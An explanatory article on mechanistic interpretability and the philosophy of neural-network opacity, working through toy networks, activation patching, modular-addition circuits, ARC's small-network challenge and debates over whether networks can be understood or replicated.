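# Whether the Inner Workings of Neural Networks Can Be Scientifically Analysed and Replicated

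## What can be seen inside a neural network, and what is in dispute

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another by multiplying, adding and applying a few fixed rules. The language models behind chat assistants are neural networks. They take in text as numbers and output a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. What a network computes depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training. Current language models have from under a billion to many trillions of parameters, according to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion.

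Anyone who has the file of a neural network's parameters can read each one, copy it, or change it and run the network again, which nobody can do with a brain. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about how much this access helps people understand what a network does or rebuild it. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it comes from differences in what people mean by "understand" and "replicate".

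### A network small enough to check by hand

An earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) uses a tiny network from another textbook to show how the arithmetic works. The network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. It computes "exclusive or", a logical function that outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise.

Each neuron in this network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number (the bias), and replaces the result with 0 if it is negative. This last step is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. The final result is the neuron's activation, which changes with the input, while the weights and biases (the network's parameters) stay the same.

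Call the hidden neurons A and B, and the inputs x₁ and x₂. The whole network is then:

- A = ReLU(1·x₁ + 1·x₂ + 0)
- B = ReLU(1·x₁ + 1·x₂ − 1)
- output = ReLU(1·A − 2·B + 0)

The network's nine parameters are six weights and three biases. Suppose both inputs are 1. Neuron A gets 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. Neuron B gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The output is 2 − (2 × 1) = 0, which is correct. The other inputs are just as quick to work through. The last column below shows what happens if someone forces B to stay at 0.

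| Inputs | A | B | Output | Output with B held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The network fails without the ReLU rule. For inputs 0, 0, neuron B would have the value −1, and the output would be 0 + 2 = 2 instead of 0. More generally, a stack of layers that only multiply and add is equivalent to a single layer. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit of the kind then in use cannot compute exclusive or.

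One can also describe the network in words. Neuron A counts how many inputs are on. Neuron B is active only when both are on, and the output subtracts twice B from the count, which corrects the one case where the count gives the wrong answer. This description is correct and useful, but a person has to work it out from the nine parameters. That takes a minute or two, and the argument about large networks is largely about whether anything comparable is possible with billions of parameters.

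### How training sets the numbers

The textbook simply specifies these weights. In practice, a procedure called gradient descent finds them, as an example with one weight shows. If the weight from B to the output were −1, with the other eight parameters as above, inputs 1, 1 would give an output of 2 − 1 = 1, where the right answer is 0. Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. Here the loss is the square of the difference between the output and the right answer, which is 1. Calculus gives the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes: 2 × (output − right answer) × B = 2 × 1 × 1 = 2. The rate is positive, so lowering the weight lowers the loss. A step of one tenth of that rate moves the weight to −1.2, and the output falls to 0.8. Repeating the step gradually moves the weight towards −2. The other three inputs do not change this weight, because B is 0 for all of them.

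Real training starts from small random numbers and adjusts all the parameters together. Backpropagation, an algorithm that came into wide use after 1986, makes this practical by working backwards from the loss through the layers to calculate how fast the loss changes with each parameter. A language model is trained mainly to predict the next piece of text. The training program compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the parameters to make the right continuation a little more probable. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on more than 15 trillion pieces of text. Later stages of training adjust the parameters further, using instructions with good responses, pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and problems with checkable solutions.

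People choose the layout of the network, the data, the loss and settings such as the step size, but they do not write the procedure that the finished network follows. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) starts from this distinction between the training process, which developers design, and the resulting capabilities, which are learned. A trained weight has no author who can say what it is for, as a line in a conventional program does.

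### The parts of a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers. This list starts the token's residual stream, a running total to which every later layer adds its result. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the residual stream to a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers pass information to one another only through it. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads, each of which copies information into a token's residual stream from that of an earlier token or from its own. An MLP layer works on each token separately and contains neurons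 much like A and B, typically four times as many as there are numbers in the residual stream. After the last layer, a final multiplication turns the running total into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

The residual stream holds hundreds of numbers per token in small models and can hold tens of thousands in large ones. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers. All the computation in these models is arithmetic of the sort in the toy network, and anyone who has the weights can inspect it.

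Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain this arithmetic, mostly use two units of description. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". In the toy network, B represents the feature "both inputs are 1". In a large network, a feature seldom has its own neuron. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, formally define features as directions in the space of activations, meaning patterns spread over many neurons. A single neuron may also respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. One common remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to separate the features.

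A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable step of computation. In small transformers without MLP layers, Elhage and colleagues described a circuit that continues repeated text. Given "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". One attention head marks each token with the token before it. A head in a later layer finds the earlier token marked "cat", which is "sat", and copies it forward as the likely next word. The second head uses the first head's output, so the circuit needs at least two attention layers, and the researchers found it only in models that had them.

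### Switching parts off and swapping them

Plausible explanations of what a part of a network does are easy to invent, so researchers test them by interfering with the part. Ablation means switching the part off and seeing what changes. The last column of the table shows the answers with B ablated. Three of the four are unchanged, and the fourth goes from 0 to 2, which fits the description of B as the neuron that handles the case where both inputs are on. The same test works on a language model. In an example from the course slides *NLP1 Intro to Interpretability 2025*, a model given the text "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" assigns "35" a probability of 0.40, and setting the output of one component to zero lowers that to 0.15. The component evidently affects the answer, but the drop alone does not show what it contributes.

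Even in the toy case, ablation has the drawback of putting the network in a state it never enters by itself. With B held at 0 and both inputs on, the network outputs 2, which it never otherwise does. Activation patching avoids the arbitrary zero. The experimenter saves activations from a run on one input and writes them over the corresponding activations in a run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

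*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a browser tool that lets non-experts try the technique, illustrates it with two landmarks. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter then runs the Colosseum text again, but at one layer and one token replaces the contents of the residual stream with those from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now predicts "Paris", the transplanted numbers were enough, in that setting, to change the answer. If it still predicts "Rome", the relevant information is somewhere else. A single patch reveals little about the model as a whole, so researchers normally repeat the test across many layers, token positions and pairs of texts.

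Patching is stronger evidence than reading the activations alone. In Lincroft and colleagues' demonstration, converting the model's state at the word "Tower" back into vocabulary at layer 20 gives "France" as the top-ranked token and "Paris" as the third. The information is therefore present, but a model may hold information that it never uses. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right apparatus might recover the word from the ripples, but that is no reason to think that the pond represents the word.

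### What it means to replicate a network, and to understand one

In the weakest sense, replicating a neural network means running a copy of it. This requires the parameters and a program that performs the arithmetic, but no understanding of how the network works. Whether outsiders can do it depends mainly on whether the developer publishes the parameters, though they also need a big enough computer. Developers of open-weight models publish them, while developers of closed models let people use the model only through a website or a programming interface.

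Retraining from the recipe instead means starting with random numbers and repeating the training, which requires the data, the settings and the computing power. Jurafsky and Martin note that the training details of closed models are not public. A developer can also publish a model's weights without publishing the data used to train it. Even with everything available, one should not expect retraining to produce the same numbers. In the toy network, doubling both weights into A and halving the weight out of it leaves every output unchanged, so infinitely many sets of parameters compute exclusive or. A retrained network therefore has to be judged by what it does, and perhaps by whether it contains similar features and circuits.

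The most demanding sense is writing out the algorithm by hand. For the toy network, that takes one line of code that returns 1 if the inputs differ. For a transformer, someone would have to know the network's procedure well enough to program it without consulting the weights. Researchers can already do the reverse. Millière and Buckner mention RASP, a programming language whose programs researchers can compile into the weights of a working transformer. This proves that a transformer can run an algorithm that a person wrote, but it leaves open whether a person could write down the algorithm that training produced.

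"Understanding" a network is just as ambiguous. It can mean knowing why the network produced a particular output, such as "Rome" in response to this sentence. It can also mean knowing what the network has learned, such as how it recalls the location of any landmark, including ones that nobody has tested. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka reserve "explainability" for questions about outputs and "interpretability" for questions about internal workings. Sharkey and colleagues make much the same distinction, between asking why a model made one decision and asking how it solves a whole class of problems. One successful patch can partly explain why the network answered "Rome", but it explains much less about how the network recalls landmarks in general.

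A third question is why training produced this procedure when others would have fitted the data. The finished weights may hold clues, but a proper answer usually requires repeating the training with different data or starting weights to see whether the same procedure emerges. Someone with a perfect copy of a closed model but no access to its training data could make real progress on the first two questions and still be unable to answer this one.

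### The three positions

The positions below do not all answer the same question, and a person can consistently hold more than one of them.

The scientific position is that neural networks can be studied in the same way as other physical systems. Researchers form a hypothesis about a mechanism, alter its parts and repeat the experiment. They have better access to a network than biologists have to any living brain. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka draw this parallel explicitly and treat networks as objects of study as well as tools.

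Those who consider neural networks opaque argue that a person can read every number in a network without understanding what the numbers do. Some of them think the obstacle is practical, because networks are large and entangled, and that better methods might overcome it. Others think networks are opaque in principle. Philosophers have several competing definitions of opacity. Millière and Buckner are hopeful about experiments that intervene on networks, but they agree that the processing inside is typically opaque even to people with full access to the weights.

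Proponents of the human-only position maintain that only human minds can use the procedures behind human abilities, such as understanding a sentence. On this view, a network that gives the same answers as a person must use different procedures, so even a complete and correct account of the network would not explain the human ability.

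## The case that networks can be studied like any other physical system

Someone who has a neural network's weights can copy and change them, record every activation, and repeat a run exactly. If the task has few enough possible inputs, they can also try them all. A neuroscientist, by contrast, can record from only a small share of the cells in a living brain and cannot run the same moment twice.

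Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare researchers who study neural networks to a physicist who knows every fundamental particle and force and can move atoms at will. They find this a strange position. A network is a mathematical object, and mathematicians normally study such objects by proving theorems. Researchers experiment on networks because a network's complete formal description does not explain why it works. They have to propose features and then look for them, much as physicists proposed subatomic particles. The comparison with physical systems is therefore about method, and accepting it does not require believing that a network is made of matter.

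Full access makes experiments easy, but it does not guarantee that they will reveal anything orderly. People who think networks can be studied scientifically therefore also need to claim that there is order inside them.

### Features, circuits and universality

The best-known version of that claim comes from Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*. They had spent thousands of hours examining neurons in image-recognition networks, mainly InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into categories such as breeds of dog. Their model was early cell theory. In 1839 Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells, two of which biologists still accept, while the third (that cells form much as crystals do) was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought it useful to state their own three claims just as boldly, and called them speculative:

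- Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and people can rigorously study and understand them.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also rigorously study and understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks. This is the universality claim.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" describes its evidence for universality as anecdotal. That evidence was a couple of simple visual features that kept appearing in several networks. If universality is false, according to the paper, circuits research could survive, but researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

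Olah and colleagues argued that the study of neural networks could be a science because circuits are small. It is hard to say anything reliably true about the behaviour of a whole network. A claim about a dozen connected features is much easier to test, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when they edit its weights. But each tested claim covers very little, and Olah and colleagues could only hope that claims about whole models would eventually break down into claims about circuits. They also conceded that researchers in the field did not agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge results, and they compared it to the fields that the historian Thomas Kuhn described as not yet having a paradigm.

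They themselves reported one serious obstacle, polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings feeds another with five, a researcher has to disentangle 25 connections from a single weight.

### What would count as an explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a reason to expect that a trained network contains explanations of its outputs. Such a network often gives correct answers on inputs that were not in its training data. It could not do this by storing answers, so training must have built some regularity of the data into the network's internal structure. On their view, the steps from input to output are already an explanation of the output, which the researcher has to extract.

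On this account, an explanation can be wrong even if it predicts every output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if its outputs match the network's, and explanatorily faithful only if its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. For the exclusive-or network, "Output 1 if the inputs differ" gives the right output in all four cases but leaves out the intermediate steps. "Count the inputs that are on, then subtract two if both are on" also matches what neurons A and B do.

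They set four criteria for a mechanistic explanation:

- It is model-level, meaning that it explains the network itself. A chatbot may also include search tools, hidden prompts or several networks working together, and these fall outside it.
- It is ontic: it refers to things that are really in the network, where a rule of thumb might rely on convenient fictions.
- It is causal-mechanistic, so it follows the process from start to finish without gaps. A correlation does not qualify, and neither does a statement of purpose such as "the heart is for pumping blood".
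- It is falsifiable, so an experiment could show that it is wrong.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the claim that networks have structure to the claim that people can understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this second claim the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They describe it as a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability is a hopeless project if it is false. They also allow that some networks may rely on memorised answers or a collection of unreliable shortcuts. Only worked examples can help to settle whether the principle holds.

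### Addition on a circle

The most complete example is a small transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained on addition modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The answer in this kind of addition is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network has one attention layer with four heads and one MLP layer with 512 neurons. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right while failing on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

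The procedure that Nanda and colleagues found inside the network places numbers at equal intervals around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, so that adding two numbers means adding their angles. The network stores each number's position as the cosine and sine of its angle, and combines these values using identities from school trigonometry.

A sum modulo 5 is small enough to do by hand. With five numbers, each is 72° further round the circle than the one before. The sum 3 + 4, for example, should give 2.

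1. Look up the coordinates. The number 3 is at 216°, with cosine −0.809 and sine −0.588. The number 4 is at 288°, with cosine 0.309 and sine −0.951.
2. Combine them. The cosine of the summed angle is cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b, which is −0.250 − 0.559 = −0.809. The sine is sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b, which is −0.182 + 0.769 = 0.588 after rounding. These are the coordinates of 144°, where the number 2 is.
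3. Score each possible answer c by multiplying the two cosines, multiplying the two sines, and adding the results. This gives the cosine of the angle between the sum and c, which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. Repeat the whole calculation with a different spacing, here 144° per number, and add up the scores.

| Possible answer | Score with 72° steps | Score with 144° steps | Total |
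|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

The second spacing matters much more when the modulus is large. With 113 numbers on one circle, the correct answer scores 1 and the nearest wrong answers score 0.998, so the margin is tiny. The trained network uses five spacings, or frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, measured in 113ths of a turn. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high also scores 0.998. Adding the scores from all five frequencies with equal weight gives that wrong answer about 1.4 and the correct answer 5.

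Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence that the network does this. The table of coordinates it uses to look up numbers contains significant amounts of only six frequencies, five of which matter later. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. A weighted sum of the five cosine scores accounts for 95% of the variation in the about 1.4 million final scores the network produces across all possible additions.

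They then altered the network to match the explanation and measured the loss.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Remove all but the five frequencies from the final scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP layer that carry the five cosines and sines | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

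The last result is worse than guessing at random, so the network needs those ten directions. The rows above it show that it needs little else. In two of them the altered network does better than the original, which suggests that what the researchers removed was mostly noise. Their account therefore simplifies the network slightly, as physicists do when they ignore friction in a pendulum. It leaves out the other 79 neurons and the remaining 5% of the variation, which seem to matter very little on this task.

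The explanation also helped show why training produced this procedure. Because Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to track, they could go back through the training run and watch the circuit form. It grew between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, well before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The jump came as the network lost its memorised answers. The researchers attribute this to weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks the weights and so favours solutions that need smaller ones. Without weight decay or a similar rule, their networks never grokked.

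The result has held up under at least one drastic change to the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that transformers whose weights can take only two or three values tended to learn similar algorithms for modular addition, although the added noise made the algorithms harder to read.

Modular addition is an unusually favourable case, however, because mathematicians already knew the identities and the researchers could recognise them in the weights. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) warns that exact analysis would be difficult for other kinds of modular arithmetic, because some of the operations have no such algorithm to look for. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks trained on modular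 addition.

### Curve detectors written by hand

InceptionV1 performs a task closer to practical use, and Olah and colleagues rebuilt a small piece of the network. One of its early layers contains a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle.

The researchers gave seven arguments that these neurons are curve detectors. Computer-generated images designed to excite one of the neurons as much as possible contain curves, and so do the photographs that excite it most. When the researchers rotated one of those photographs, the neuron's response faded and the response of the next neuron in the family grew. They also examined the 5 × 5 grid of weights that connects each simpler curve detector in an earlier layer to a full one. Between detectors of the same orientation,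 the positive weights form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. The later neuron in effect responds to short pieces of curve at each point along a longer one. Detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights and suppress the later neuron.

For the seventh argument, the researchers rebuilt the detectors by setting all the weights by hand, using only their account of how the detectors work. The rebuilt detectors behaved much like the originals. This is replication in the most demanding sense, though only for one family of neurons in a large network.

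*Zoom In* does not quantify the resemblance, so this evidence is less exact than the tests on the adding network. Olah and colleagues also say that many of the smaller weights have no known role, and that the neurons might occasionally respond to something other than curves. Still, the example shows that the approach can work on a network trained on ordinary photographs, where nobody knew beforehand which algorithm to look for.

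### Different algorithms for the same sums

One challenge to the scientific position comes from its best example. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar small transformers on addition modulo 59 and found that some do not use the procedure Nanda and colleagues had described. The paper calls Nanda's procedure the Clock and the alternative the Pizza.

The Pizza algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but then it finds the midpoint between the two inputs. On a 12-hour clock face, for example, 1 and 3 add up to 4, and their midpoint lies towards 2. The numbers 7 and 9 add up to 16, which is also 4 o'clock, and their midpoint lies towards 8. Every other pair with this sum has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only needs to work out which line the midpoint is on, or which pair of opposite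 pizza slices contains it. It can do this with absolute values, which ReLU neurons produce easily, while the Clock algorithm has to multiply one input's coordinates by the other's.

The midpoint of two inputs doesn't identify their sum when they are directly opposite each other. The pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are different. The Pizza explanation, unlike the Clock explanation, therefore predicts that a network's confidence in its answer will be lower when the inputs are far apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in a network whose attention heads they had fixed to give every token the same weight. When they reduced that network to a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. The full network overcomes this weakness by using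 several circles, with different pairs of numbers opposite each other.

Which algorithm a network learns depends on details of its design. Zhong and colleagues varied a setting that ran from fixed attention to normal attention, and found a sharp change from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock algorithm as they increased it. In wider networks, the change came at a higher setting. Some networks seemed to use both algorithms.

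Another of their results is more awkward for the scientific position. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained arranged the numbers in circles, by a strict criterion. Among transformers with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left them for later study. The 2023 explanation of addition modulo 113 therefore fitted only some small transformers, though a reader could easily have assumed that it covered them all.

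Explanations of neural networks can be tested and replaced, as in other sciences. Zhong and colleagues rejected the Clock explanation for some networks because it made predictions that failed, and they proposed another that did better. Variation between solutions can also be studied in its own right. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured how much the internal solutions differ across thousands of networks that perform equally well, and examined what makes them differ more or less.

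McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, go further and argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an old result about finding a number from its remainders. For example, the numbers from 0 to 90 that leave remainder 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that leave remainder 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists, so the two remainders are enough to identify it.

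A prime modulus such as 59 or 113 has no smaller factors to supply such clues, but McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar approximately. Each neuron works at one frequency and is active only for answers that are close together on that frequency's circle. A single frequency leaves many candidate answers, which the network narrows to one by combining several frequencies. They prove, for an idealised model of the neurons, that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their trained networks followed this pattern. They report that the same description fits networks with one to four layers, including Clock and Pizza networks.

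Whether this restores the idea of a single algorithm depends on how much detail one wants. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a standard method of searching a network of connections, which programmers can implement with different data structures and still call by one name. The comparison is fair, but to predict whether a particular neural network will be less confident about inputs that are far apart, one has to know whether it is a Clock or a Pizza, which their general description does not specify. Past attempts at unification also give some reason for caution. As McCracken and colleagues recount, one group proposed a single algorithm for modular addition and for combining permutations, but a later group found a different mechanism in networks trained on permutations under identical conditions.

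### A microprocessor examined like a brain

In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the argument from full access in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from the 1970s, while it ran three video games, and studied it with methods that neuroscientists use on brains. They could record from every transistor and disable any of them. Disabling certain transistors stopped one game from starting but left the others working. A researcher who knew nothing about chips might wrongly conclude that these transistors were specific to that game, when each of them does a simple operation that the game's program happens to need. The methods found many patterns in the data but did not reveal how the designers had organised the chip.

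This is a strong objection to the view that complete data and the freedom to switch parts off are enough to understand a system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not hold that view, and they cite the study when they imagine a biologist with complete knowledge of every cell. The objection is weaker against the scientific position as a whole, because engineers do understand microprocessors and only a particular set of methods failed.

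The best work on neural networks also uses methods that Jonas and Kording's imaginary neuroscientist did not have. Several of the seven arguments about curve detectors, such as testing the neurons on artificial images, come from research on animal vision, but the last three rely on reading the weights and working out what they compute. Nanda and colleagues switched off frequencies, but they also wrote a formula for the MLP neurons and showed that the network still worked when the formula replaced them. A list of which transistors each game needs would not let anyone do this.

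Because the chip's design was already known, Jonas and Kording could see that their methods had failed. A trained network has no blueprint to check against, so researchers who misinterpret the network may have no easy way to find out.

### Tiny networks that nobody has fully explained

One objection is that even the smallest networks are hard to understand. To show this, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, published *AlgZoo* in January 2026, a collection of networks that have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and do simple tasks. The largest one that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. The next largest on which they had spent substantial effort has 432, and they failed to understand it as fully.

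All the networks they describe in detail find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These are recurrent networks, which read the list one number at a time and update a set of hidden neurons after each one.

| Length of list | Hidden neurons | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | Over 99.99% | Fully understood |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less fully understood |
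| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | Not fully understood |

The 10-parameter network is simple enough that ARC rewrote it by hand. In the handmade version, one hidden neuron subtracts the first number from the second, and the other subtracts the second from the first. ReLU sets whichever result is negative to zero. Given 3 and then 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, so the network picks the first position, where the smaller number is. This version is always right, while the trained network makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries because two of its internal quantities are not quite equal. ARC's researchers worked out that error rate from the weights alone.

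The researchers use "explanation" to mean that calculation, which estimates how accurate the network is from its structure, without running it on examples. To be useful, the estimate should be at least as good as one obtained from random examples with the same amount of computing. To count as full understanding, the explanation must also limit what it assumes about the weights. All the surprising facts it takes as given, measured in bits, must total no more than the amount of selection that training applied to the network. For the 10-parameter network the total was about 40 bits, which the researchers thought was plausibly low enough. The condition rules out explanations that check every case, because the number of cases grows exponentially as networks get deeper.

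ARC's researchers learned a good deal about the 432-parameter network. One neuron holds roughly the largest number seen so far, leaving out the most recent. Another holds how far the most recent number exceeds that maximum. Three more have related functions. Extending this idea, the researchers built a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, more often than the trained one. But theirs needs 22 hidden neurons to the trained network's 16, and they could not match most of the trained neurons to anything in it. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms, they had an algorithm that does the same task but no evidence that the trained network uses it. Outsiders who took up ARC's challenge have since described how more of the neurons behave. They relied largely on watching the network run, whereas ARC had asked for an estimate deduced from the weights.

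A defender of the scientific position can reply that ARC's standard is very demanding. Few biologists could deduce how often an organ fails from its structure alone, yet nobody concludes that organs can't be studied scientifically. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that how precise an explanation should be depends on its purpose. A rough explanation may be enough to steer a model, while a safety guarantee needs a much more precise one. By most ordinary standards, five neurons out of sixteen and a working imitation would count as a promising start.

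The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to explain. Going by the dimensions Nanda and colleagues give, their modular addition network has more than 220,000 parameters, about 500 times as many as the one ARC failed to explain. It was easier to explain because modular addition is so regular that one formula, with a few settings changed, describes hundreds of neurons. This supports the case for scientific analysis, since large networks might turn out to be regular too. But success on modular addition is weak evidence about less regular tasks, which probably include most of what language models do.

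In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported a way to estimate a network's average output from its weights without running it. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. These networks were untrained, with random weights, so they contained no learned algorithm to explain. An ARC researcher, discussing how to find the structure that training adds, wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that the group did not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". The researcher added that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign.

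In a 2026 post, *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director defends the view that neural networks can be studied scientifically. The post describes a current language model as a black box of incomprehensible arithmetic whose success rate on a set of maths problems can't be predicted without running it. But the director argues that the model differs from other computational systems only in being far more complex. When mathematicians and physicists have met a surprising regularity in a computation, such as billiard balls that gather on one side of a simulated table, they have nearly always found an explanation eventually. The first bet is that neural networks also have good explanations, which the director thinks very likely. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour in the first place, so that an automated search could explain what training has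 produced. The director puts the chance of that at less than even.

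## The case that networks are opaque

People who call neural networks opaque may mean only that somebody has not been told how a network works, or they may mean that no human could ever know. These claims need very different support, but writers sometimes assert the second and give reasons only for the first.

### Secrecy, ignorance and complexity

In a 2016 paper, Jenna Burrell named three sources of opacity, which Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, list as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. Their example of secrecy is COMPAS, a program US courts use to estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. Outsiders can't inspect it because it is proprietary, although its documentation suggests it is not too complex to follow.

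A network may be opaque to some people because its owner keeps the details secret or because they lack the technical knowledge to understand it. This kind of opacity can be removed by publishing the details or learning the subject. The philosopher Vincent Müller calls it "shallow opacity" in *Deep opacity in AI* (2025). For example, a bank may tell a customer that "the system has decided" when the bank itself could find out why.

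Only scale and complexity can make a network opaque to an expert who has all the weights, and complexity seems to matter more. A person could write all the weights of ARC's 432-parameter network on a few sheets of paper, but ARC's experts could not fully explain it. The difficulty is in how the weights work together. On its own, Burrell's third source of opacity means "not yet understood", which leaves open what better methods might achieve.

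### Steps that nobody can follow

The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the term "epistemic opacity" in 2004 for computer simulations with too many steps for anyone to inspect. His 2009 definition, which Müller quotes, is relative to a person and a time. A process is opaque to someone at a given moment if they do not yet know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements, roughly those that bear on whether and why the result is right. Humphreys also defined a stronger kind, essential opacity, which Ratti (2026) discusses in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. Here the person cannot know all the relevant elements because of the kind of being they are, so the process is not understandable, at least by humans.

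Large networks meet the stronger definition if every arithmetic step is relevant. Someone who did one multiplication per second would need nearly 13,000 years to follow Llama 3.1 405B through a single token. But nobody could follow every step of a program that adds up a trillion receipts either, and that program is easy to understand. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, point out that writers often leave "epistemically relevant" vague. If the relevant elements are only those that a good explanation would mention, then a person can know nearly all of them for the network that adds modulo 113: five frequencies, a formula and some trigonometry. Whether a language model is essentially opaque therefore depends on whether it has a comparable explanation, which can't be determined from the definition.

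Humphreys later described a problem more specific to neural networks, "representational opacity". As Ratti explains it, people know little about how a deep network builds its representations, and the representations are hard to read because they are implicit and distributed. "Implicit" means someone has to infer what a representation refers to, often without a known method. "Distributed" means features are spread over overlapping sets of neurons. In most scientific models, by contrast, one variable stands for one thing, such as the number of foxes in a forest.

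Most of this opacity means "not yet understood", since new methods may be found. Humphreys also made the bolder suggestion that a network may represent aspects of the world that humans cannot interpret at all. In a 2017 paper, Alvarado and Humphreys asked whether some representations are permanently unknowable, though asking the question does not show that any are. One reason to take this possibility seriously is that, according to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), researchers had by then found circuits in real language models only by first writing down a full description of the algorithm they were looking for. That method would miss any procedure that nobody had thought of.

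Ratti accepts that networks are opaque in this sense but thinks it matters only for some purposes. A biologist who wants to explain a cancer has to match the parts of a network to genes and processes, and then match the relations between them. Ratti considers this impossible for the large models that predict best. Someone who only wants to sort tumours into molecular types can check the network's answers against clinical and laboratory measurements. Doboszewski and Elder reach a similar conclusion about black hole imaging, where they would let astronomers use an opaque algorithm if other methods provide independent checks on its results. Such checks are a good reason to use a network, but they don't make it easier to understand. Ratti also warns that biologists who rely on these tools may drift towards questions the tools can answer, and away from explanation.

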